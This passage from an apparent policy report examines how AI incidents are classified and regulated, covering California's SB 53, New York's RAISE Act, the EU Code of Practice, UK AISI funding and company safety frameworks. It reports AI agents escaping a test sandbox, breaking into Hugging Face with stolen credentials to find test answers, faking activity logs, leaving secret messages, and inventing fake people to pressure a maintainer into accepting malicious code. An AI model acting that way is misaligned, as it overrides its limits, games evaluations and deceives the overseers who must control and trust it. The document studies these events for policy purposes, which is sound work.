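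A year later, the FBI and other agencies were investigating the commune for wiretapping and immigration fraud when informants told them that members had begun contaminating the salad bars in August 1984. The members wanted to influence the November election for county commissioners, who would make decisions about the commune's land. In October 1985 the director of the state health laboratory found a vial of dried salmonella at the commune, and tests showed it was identical to the outbreak strain. Indictments followed in March 1986, and courts convicted two members, a nurse and the secretary to the commune's leader.

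The most important health measures didn't depend on knowing who had contaminated the food or whether they meant to. Doctors reported cases, the laboratory identified the bacterium, interviewers traced it to salad bars, and officials closed them, which removed the route by which the bacteria reached people. We can't easily tell how many illnesses this prevented, because the commune might have stopped anyway. It might also have switched to another food, which an infected cook would not do. The Dalles is therefore better evidence of how these measures work against attackers who don't adapt than against those who do.

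Not knowing the cause did affect prevention. The investigators recommended that restaurant workers return to work only once they were healthy and had tested negative for salmonella. This protects diners from infected workers, but not from a customer who deliberately contaminates the food. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) later drew attention to the vulnerability of self-service food. Having staff serve the salad from behind a counter would have reduced the risk from both poisoners and diners with dirty hands, so attention to the mechanism would have helped even before anyone knew the motive.

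The delay also left the culprits free for a year, with a supply of the bacteria still at the commune. Investigators could make the match because they had a record of the outbreak strain to compare with the vial. Responders to an AI incident have a similar reason to save logs and copies of affected systems before wiping and restoring them, even if they are sure a fault caused the harm.

The week that investigators needed in the Robot Insurgency scenario seems optimistic compared with The Dalles, and even more so compared with Bhopal, where people have disagreed about the cause for forty years. Computer intrusions can leave better records than bacteria do, but an intruder can also delete or fake those records.

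### The Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media UK reported in *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the apparent attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that, according to OpenAI, an agent running on some of its most advanced models had escaped an isolated environment during a security test and reached the internet.

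Finding the source did not settle the question of intent. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who said that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what it was asked. Stokel-Walker adds that it pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. Both descriptions can be true, because people gave the agent its aim but did not want the means it used, so whether the break-in was deliberate depends on whose intent counts.

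Under either description, a company in Hugging Face's position first has to remove the intruder, close the gap it came through and replace any stolen passwords. Attribution can still help with this work, because the operator of an AI agent may be able to switch it off, while a criminal has no reason to stop when asked.

*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes during hacking tests, and that the UK AI Security Institute reported its own in August. In the institute's most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people online to press the project's maintainer into approving it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. This would look like ordinary human fraud to a maintainer, and the safe first response is to refuse the code whether it comes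 from a person or an AI agent.

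## What California's law counts as an AI safety incident

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Whether it was also legally required to report it depended mainly on California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and was the first American law of its kind. The law requires developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Those with revenues above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk".

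Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that bill would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". Because SB 53 has so few other requirements, its effect depends heavily on how it defines those two terms.

### Catastrophic risk

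Legislators divided catastrophic risks by intent in the statute's opening findings, which refer to risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", but they did not use this division in the definitions. The table breaks down the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, using the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Part of the definition | What it rests on |
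|---|---|
| The risk is "foreseeable and material" | What the developer could be expected to foresee, which concerns fault but not intent |
| A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Consequence |
| The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mechanism |
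| The model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | Mechanism, though "attack" suggests an aim |
| With no meaningful human oversight, the model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Intent, because these crimes depend on a state of mind |
| The model evades the control of its developer or user | Mechanism |

A risk has to meet the first two conditions and any one of the other four. The definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, information that people could easily get elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

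The cyberattack clause focuses on models that act autonomously, whereas the usual emphasis is on malicious people. It covers a model that attacks a hospital on its own, but not the same attack when a criminal directs the model through each step.

The clause about crimes is harder to apply because some crimes, such as theft, require intent. Suppose a model that manages a company's accounts sends money to the wrong bank. It might have misread a number, which would be careless at worst if a human did it, or it might have been trying to buy itself more computing power, which would be theft if a human did it. The two transfers could look identical, so whoever applies the clause has to decide what the model was trying to do.

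The list of crimes also omits manslaughter, so a model that killed sixty patients by carelessly rearranging their treatment might fall outside the definition. The AI system that blacks out several cities to protect the grid's equipment might also fall outside it, even if it ran on a frontier model and did more than a billion dollars of damage. It would have used the controls its operators gave it, so it would not have attacked a computer or evaded anyone's control.

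### Critical safety incidents

Developers have to report four kinds of incident.

| Critical safety incident | What it rests on | Does someone have to suffer harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury | Mechanism and consequence | Yes |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Consequence, plus one of the four kinds of model behaviour above | Yes, on a very large scale |
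| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Consequence | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Mechanism, and arguably the AI system's intent | No |

None of these depends on whether a person intended the harm. The clause on weights covers both a thief who steals them and a model that copies itself to another server, if someone is hurt as a result.

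The statute does not define loss of control. Researchers disagree about the term, as Stix and colleagues found, but the disagreement matters less here because the injury requirement excludes most disputed cases. The coding system that deleted a company's database would not count under any definition, since it injured nobody.

Only the deception clause covers near misses. It has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so a company does not have to report a model that lies during a test for deception. The statute does not define deception. The word usually implies an intent to mislead, so applying the clause in that sense would require a finding about the model's aims. A behavioural definition like the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would avoid the need for such a finding.

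The deception must also target the developer. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer. That deception would not qualify by itself, because it targeted an outsider.

### Who receives the reports

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, California's counterpart to FEMA, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to the office needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too.

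An earlier draft of the bill would have sent reports to the Attorney General and set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 deaths, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. The Attorney General still enforces the final law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Separating the job of receiving reports from enforcement makes sense, because an emergency agency can act on a report without deciding whether anyone deserves punishment.

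Large developers must also send the Office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their published plans must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The state can therefore learn of misalignment before it harms anyone, but what the Office learns depends on what each company chose to assess. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

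### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of the law because it was serious, no person intended it and nobody was injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models' closed environment had one outside connection, a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in partly with stolen credentials.

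This fits two of the four kinds of behaviour in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the break-in didn't kill or injure anyone, and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three kinds of critical safety incident.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analysed the deception clause soon after the break-in and found it uncertain at every step. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but it was not yet clear whether they had tried to hide this. Better evidence came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations. According to Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs.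 Faking logs is a clear example of using deception to subvert monitoring.

The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception is narrower than KQED describes.

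The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited losses does far less harm than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. But a model that escapes, hacks a company and falsifies its logs has arguably shown most of the abilities it would need to do much worse. The statute does not specify how much evidence of higher risk is enough, so both readings are reasonable.

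The Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. OpenAI had publicly connected its models to the break-in on 21 July, so any 15-day deadline had passed by the time of the hearing. A developer can amend a report as it learns more, but only after filing one.

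### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence. Regulating AI too early may leave governments stuck with bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose what they are doing, and gives the state ways to check. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto.

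By that standard the first year was disappointing. Singer and colleagues note that models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. Yet the best-known one, the Hugging Face case, did not trigger a report under SB 53. The public learned about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

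Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar incidents they have not disclosed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Office's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary lists few incidents or none, that could mean that little went wrong or that the law's definitions excluded what went wrong.

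Singer and colleagues still consider the law a critical first step, though they want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But how useful transparency about incidents is depends on how the law defines an incident.

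Disputes over enforcement have mostly concerned what companies promised. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law with one of its releases. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found this especially embarrassing because SB 53 mainly requires a company to choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. Forlini (2026) reported that in September the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including some for loss of control. A developer's safety plan can therefore create duties about misalignment even where the incident definition does not, but a cautious company could avoid them by promising less.

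### What OpenAI and the governor want to change

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The company proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

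This definition is based on mechanism. It doesn't require an injury or a finding about anyone's intent, and it would clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It is also too narrow to cover a model that copied itself within OpenAI's own network, because no third party would be involved, or a model that caused a blackout through its normal controls, because it would not have bypassed anything.

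Newsom's executive order of 18 September is broader. It required state agencies to recommend changes to the law by mid-November, including how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). The order also revived the idea of a kill switch, which was in the bill he had vetoed.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the agencies' recommendations, which came out on 18 November. The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI developers, require independent testing from training onwards, and expand incident reporting. Companies would need verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI that designs its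 own successors. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A power to shut down models does not have to depend on intent, because a dangerous model needs to be contained whether the danger comes from a criminal or from the model's own training. Reporting rules will be harder to write. If legislators removed the injury requirement but kept "loss of control", companies could argue that they never lost control of a model they stopped within an hour. Arnold and Llerena think loss of control or deception should be enough to require a report, and that some incidents involving neither should also be reported.

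### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a different definition, in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. It covered harm from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Like California's definition, it takes its test from criminal law, but it covers many more crimes than California's four. Its threshold was higher, at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model that killed 100 patients by carelessly rearranging their treatment could have qualified, if a human who did the same would have been reckless.

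However, the wider test requires an even finer judgement about the model. To tell recklessness from negligence, investigators would have to establish whether the model had recognised the risk. Its written reasoning might show this, but might also leave it out. The law could avoid this problem by listing the conduct directly, for example "causes a death while acting without supervision".

The same bill had a better rule for near misses. Developers would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, or unauthorised use of a model. They would have had to report these incidents even if nobody was hurt, provided the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had a similar list, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face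 break-in.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. Arnold and Llerena write that California, New York and Illinois now define a critical safety incident identically. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it doesn't apply to incidents outside that definition.

### The EU Code of Practice

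The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code lists misalignment as a possible source of loss of control, so these signatories have to consider it before anything has gone wrong.

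The Code's first draft, from November 2024, listed intent as an attribute of systemic risks, which could be intentional or unintentional. It also listed the actor driving the risk, which could be a state, a group, an individual or an autonomous AI agent. The final version describes risks by features such as how fast they develop, how far they reach and how hard they are to reverse. It no longer includes intent among these features, though it lists misalignment with human intent as a possible tendency of a model.

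Removing it probably helped. An assessor who had to label loss of control as intentional or unintentional would have needed to know whose intent counted, as the MIT repository's coders did. A tendency is easier to work with because a developer can test for it.

The Code is also stricter about incidents than California's law. It requires an initial report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, even if nobody is injured. These rules sort mainly by consequence and sometimes by mechanism. They still have gaps, since a three-day blackout is serious but perhaps not irreversible.

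### Should the legal definition depend on fault or on the event?

Intent and fault matter most when a court has to decide who should pay or go to prison. It would be unfair to punish a developer that took every reasonable precaution as severely as one that knew its test environment was insecure. SB 53 makes a similar distinction in its ban on misleading statements about risk, which exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

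KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face in the same way. He thought people would call it cyber-espionage and that it would probably lead to an indictment or sanctions. The federal law against hacking generally requires intentional access, so it is much harder to apply when no person chose the target. Without a rule based on fault, a victim of an AI agent could have less protection than a victim of a human hacker.

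California is now testing such a rule in court. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its products lacked adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Under this theory, the state does not have to show that OpenAI wanted the attack or that its models had intentions of their own.

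Fault is a poor test for reporting, though, because people usually establish it last. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report is supposed to produce the information investigators need, so the law should not require companies to have that information before filing. California's data breach rule already works this way. A hacked company may have to disclose a breach before anyone knows who the hacker was or what they wanted.

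A reporting rule could instead list events that engineers can see in their logs, such as a model leaving its test environment, entering an outsider's computer without permission or altering its own records. These are steps in the mechanism, like the triggers that Gomez and colleagues proposed for international escalation. Arnold and Llerena suggest broader criteria, including whether an incident was unexpected or revealed a failure of security. The security criterion is workable, but the other depends on what the company expected, so a developer that had come to expect escapes could say that the latest one did not meet it.

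The main objection is that the state would get too many reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That exclusion is reasonable for a stolen laptop, but less so for a model that breaks into another company. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by asking companies for a brief notice first and details later, and by letting them report less urgent incidents periodically.

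Companies also have reason to stay silent if a report can become evidence against them. At Bhopal, both sides held more firmly to their accounts of the leak once liability depended on them. OpenAI disclosed what its models had done and now faces a lawsuit, while a company that hid a similar escape might face nothing. Requiring companies to report escapes would reduce the advantage of hiding them. Legislators could also bar the Attorney General from using an initial report as an admission of fault. The state would lose some evidence, but it would probably hear about escapes sooner.

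## Which AI failures get tested and funded under each way of sorting

California's reporting law mostly applies once something has gone wrong. Testing and research happen earlier, but they can only catch failures that someone has decided to look for. Britain's AI Security Institute and the leading AI companies have had to decide how much of this work to devote to people misusing AI and how much to AI systems misbehaving on their own.

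### The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. According to eWeek, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias to people losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

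All of those examples involve a person using AI to do harm. Kyle (2025) repeated them in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee. AI Now, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, saw the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards defence and national security. Anyone who read only the announcement would expect work on misalignment to shrink.

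But Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". On the day he sent the letter, he cited the first *International AI Safety Report* and told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors. He said the institute would be critical to dealing with both (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The institute's published tests changed less than its new name suggests. In May 2024 it reported on five models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act as agents, and how easily users could get past their safeguards. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can obtain money and computing power and copy themselves to other machines. Those abilities matter for loss of control whether or not a person tells the agent to use them. In its 2026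 hacking tests, the institute also caught the agent that invented people to deceive a software maintainer.

These examples show that the institute still finds failures that involve no human attacker, but not how much of its effort goes to them. There is no public breakdown of its testing budget into misuse and misalignment.

The UK AI Security Institute's grants are better evidence. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. When the UK government announced the fund, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The institute says the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

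The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants how to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security", even if the systems try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Both questions apply even when no person is malicious. The institute has made misalignment fit its new name by treating the AI system itself as a possible security threat.

That works for an AI system that might attempt sabotage, but not for every kind of misalignment. Shah and colleagues count their biased loan model as misaligned, but the institute would probably classify it as bias, which the institute has said is not its focus.

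An earlier grant programme, which the government announced before the renaming, dealt with structural risks. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* that the programme made 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on what happens when AI becomes part of systems such as healthcare and energy grids. The first round of alignment grants was nearly seven times as large.

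The comparison is only weak evidence of the government's own priorities, because the alignment money comes from a coalition. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences among the funders. There is also no published funding figure for the criminal misuse team to compare with the grants.

On this evidence, the renaming led the institute to add work on misuse and drop work on bias, but not to end work on misalignment. Its largest known round of grants since then is for misalignment. The name could still matter later, since a minister who wanted to cut alignment research could point out that none of the examples in the 2025 announcement involved alignment.

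### Which risks have thresholds at AI companies

AI companies mostly sort risks by what a model can do. They pick dangerous capabilities to test for in new models, and promise extra precautions once a model crosses a threshold. A model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts by itself, so the threshold does not depend on anyone's intent. Companies consider intent later, when they choose the precautions.

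OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities. The table shows what it requires when a model reaches "High", the lower of two thresholds. It also requires security controls for all three, such as protections against theft of the model's weights.

| Capability | "High" threshold | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Before public release | None listed |
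| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Before public release | Before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant | None listed | None listed |

Another part of the framework partly fills the gaps. If a model has reached "High" in any of the three areas and can also carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment. But OpenAI puts that kind of autonomy in its "research categories", which have no thresholds of their own. These categories also include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine its own safeguards, and to hide what it can do during tests. Most of the abilities that would make a misaligned model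 dangerous are therefore in the less demanding class.

OpenAI put them there because they did not meet its criteria for tracking, not because it thinks unintended harm matters less. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that its accounts of how autonomy and self-copying could lead to disaster were not yet mature enough. Measurability is a particular problem for misalignment, because a model that hides its abilities makes the measurement unreliable. OpenAI's answer is to find a test that works despite the hiding, or to assume the worst about what the model can do. That is sensible, but a rule that never mentions intent can still favour misuse, because it is easier to test a chatbot's knowledge of biology than to write a test that gives it no incentive to cheat.

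Some misaligned behaviour also appears only after testing ends. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. This is a reasonable way to improve tests, though it depends on the first failures being mild.

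OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's code, follows the code in giving loss of control its own category, which has three tiers. A model in the middle tier can do the work of a human expert and reliably evade detection, even by people who read its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement. They measure whether a model can evade detection, not whether it tends to, so an honest model and a deceptive one with the same abilities would be in the same tier.

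OpenAI's two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. A $5 billion blackout would meet only the second threshold, whatever its cause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to giving misalignment a full threshold. Besides thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, it has one for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". An AI system crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what it is doing. It must also be plausible that the system could commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global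 catastrophe, if it were directed toward that goal "either deliberately or inadvertently". The threshold applies regardless of whose intent is behind the sabotage.

The precautions differ more than the thresholds do. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain particular defences, including filters that block dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around them. For misaligned systems, it plans to publish reports on the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to argue convincingly that its systems will not commit such sabotage, but it doesn't guarantee this. These reports are useful, but they assess the risk rather than defend against it. The difference in precautions probably reflects how much better developers understand filters than motives.

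Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example of putting mechanism first, because a single capability threshold triggers precautions against both deliberate and accidental harm. Once AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that outside users cannot cause a catastrophe with its models, that malicious employees, including the chief executive, cannot either, and that nobody has trained the models with dangerous goals on purpose or by accident.

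Companies may not know when a model has crossed a threshold, a weakness that matters more for misalignment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of research ability at which its policy then required a case about misalignment, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Anthropic had already decided to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, accordingly treats sabotage as the first of its threats from autonomous AI.

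The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has thresholds for misuse involving weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and for AI that speeds up AI research. Its approach to misalignment is more tentative and focuses on whether a model could reason well enough to undermine human control. All three companies' frameworks cover misalignment, but their precautions against misuse are more definite.

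None of the three publishes how much it spends on each. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of the few figures available, a computing overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. That figure can't be split by intent, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may detect either a user planning a crime or the model planning one.

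OpenAI's recent practice suggests that the split matters less to engineers than the frameworks imply. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face break-in, which no person intended, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the higher threshold for hacking, as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI responded to both with more secure research environments, more monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that threshold, and discussed protection against "cyber abuse" together with alignment.

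By November, OpenAI was describing its precautions by stage. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company contains models during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment together after release. This order makes sense because the stage determines what a model can reach and who can instruct it. Few people can misuse a model still in research, so misalignment is the main concern there, but a misuse team would need to start work before public release.

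### Six failures sorted three ways

Two events at OpenAI in September 2026 show how the choice of scheme can matter. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Separately, Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

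The table sorts these events and four other failures by intent, mechanism and consequence, and lists the work that would most naturally be funded under each way of sorting.

| Failure | By intent | By mechanism | By consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to break into a network | Misuse: user checks, training the model to refuse | Intrusion: network security | Stolen data or lost service: recovery |
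| An agent deletes data by mistake | Mistake: reliability tests | Excessive permissions: access limits | Lost data: backups |
| OpenAI's research model gains internet access | No person wanted it, and the model's aim is uncertain: misalignment or mistake | Failed containment: isolation | Little or no direct harm: probably nothing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shows deception in tests | Misalignment: alignment research | False information to overseers: monitoring, deception tests | No harm from a public release: nothing |
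| Firms cut tests under competition | Structural risk: no obvious owner | Missing safeguard: outside audits | No harm yet: nothing |
| An AI-linked outage has no known cause | Unclassified: wait for investigators | Partly known: manual controls, saved logs | Lost service: recovery |

Someone would deal with the criminal's break-in and the deleted data under any of the three schemes. Each of the other four failures could go untested or unfunded under at least one of them.

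The research model's internet access would rank very low on a scale of damage, yet OpenAI stopped its most important training for eleven days. Sorting this incident by intent is slow because it requires finding out whether the model was looking for a way out. Sorting by intent isn't always slow, however. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, had accidentally connected a test to the public internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, so the model attacked a real website that it took for part of the simulation. That model made a mistake, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of their environment.

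An agency that sorted by intent might send the Irregular incident to people who work on reliability and the Hugging Face break-in to people who work on misalignment. An agency that sorted by mechanism would class both as containment failures, which a test environment with no route to the internet would have prevented. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had chosen this remedy and would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training. Its strongest models now continually test the containment for gaps, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

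Intent also matters. Closing the connection fixes the problem if a model reached the internet by accident, but a model that was trying to get out may look for another gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, therefore calls for investigations of misalignment incidents as well as technical safeguards.

GPT-6.1 Astra did not harm the public because OpenAI held it back, so a scheme based on losses would overlook it, as it would other near misses. A misuse filter would not have helped either, because it screens for dangerous requests, and an honest user can receive a deceptive answer. A capability threshold would not have stopped the release because, in the 2025 framework, a tendency to deceive or undermine safeguards is a research category and does not block a model on its own.

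A test of the model's behavior, with a standard it had to meet, caught the problem. Sorting by the AI system's aims and sorting by mechanism both lead to such a test, though only the first requires evidence that the model meant to mislead anyone. OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release is better evidence of commitment than a statement in a framework. But OpenAI sets the standard itself and could lower it.

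Outsiders can also learn from failures that hurt nobody if companies publish them. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. The scheme is voluntary, and it covers cases that would often fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

A company's decision to cut tests is different because no test of a model can detect it. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither a misuse budget nor an alignment budget would normally pay anyone to investigate how a company spends its staff's time.

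Competition could weaken every other precaution in the table, as the companies' own policies show. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly and that it stays more protective than the rival.

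Anthropic's argument may be right about any one company, but if every company uses it, all of them may end up with weaker tests than any of them wanted. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. That would require funding for regulators and auditors. Of the programmes described here, Britain's systemic safety grants come closest to this, but they mainly fund research on how AI affects hospitals and power grids rather than on how competition affects AI companies.

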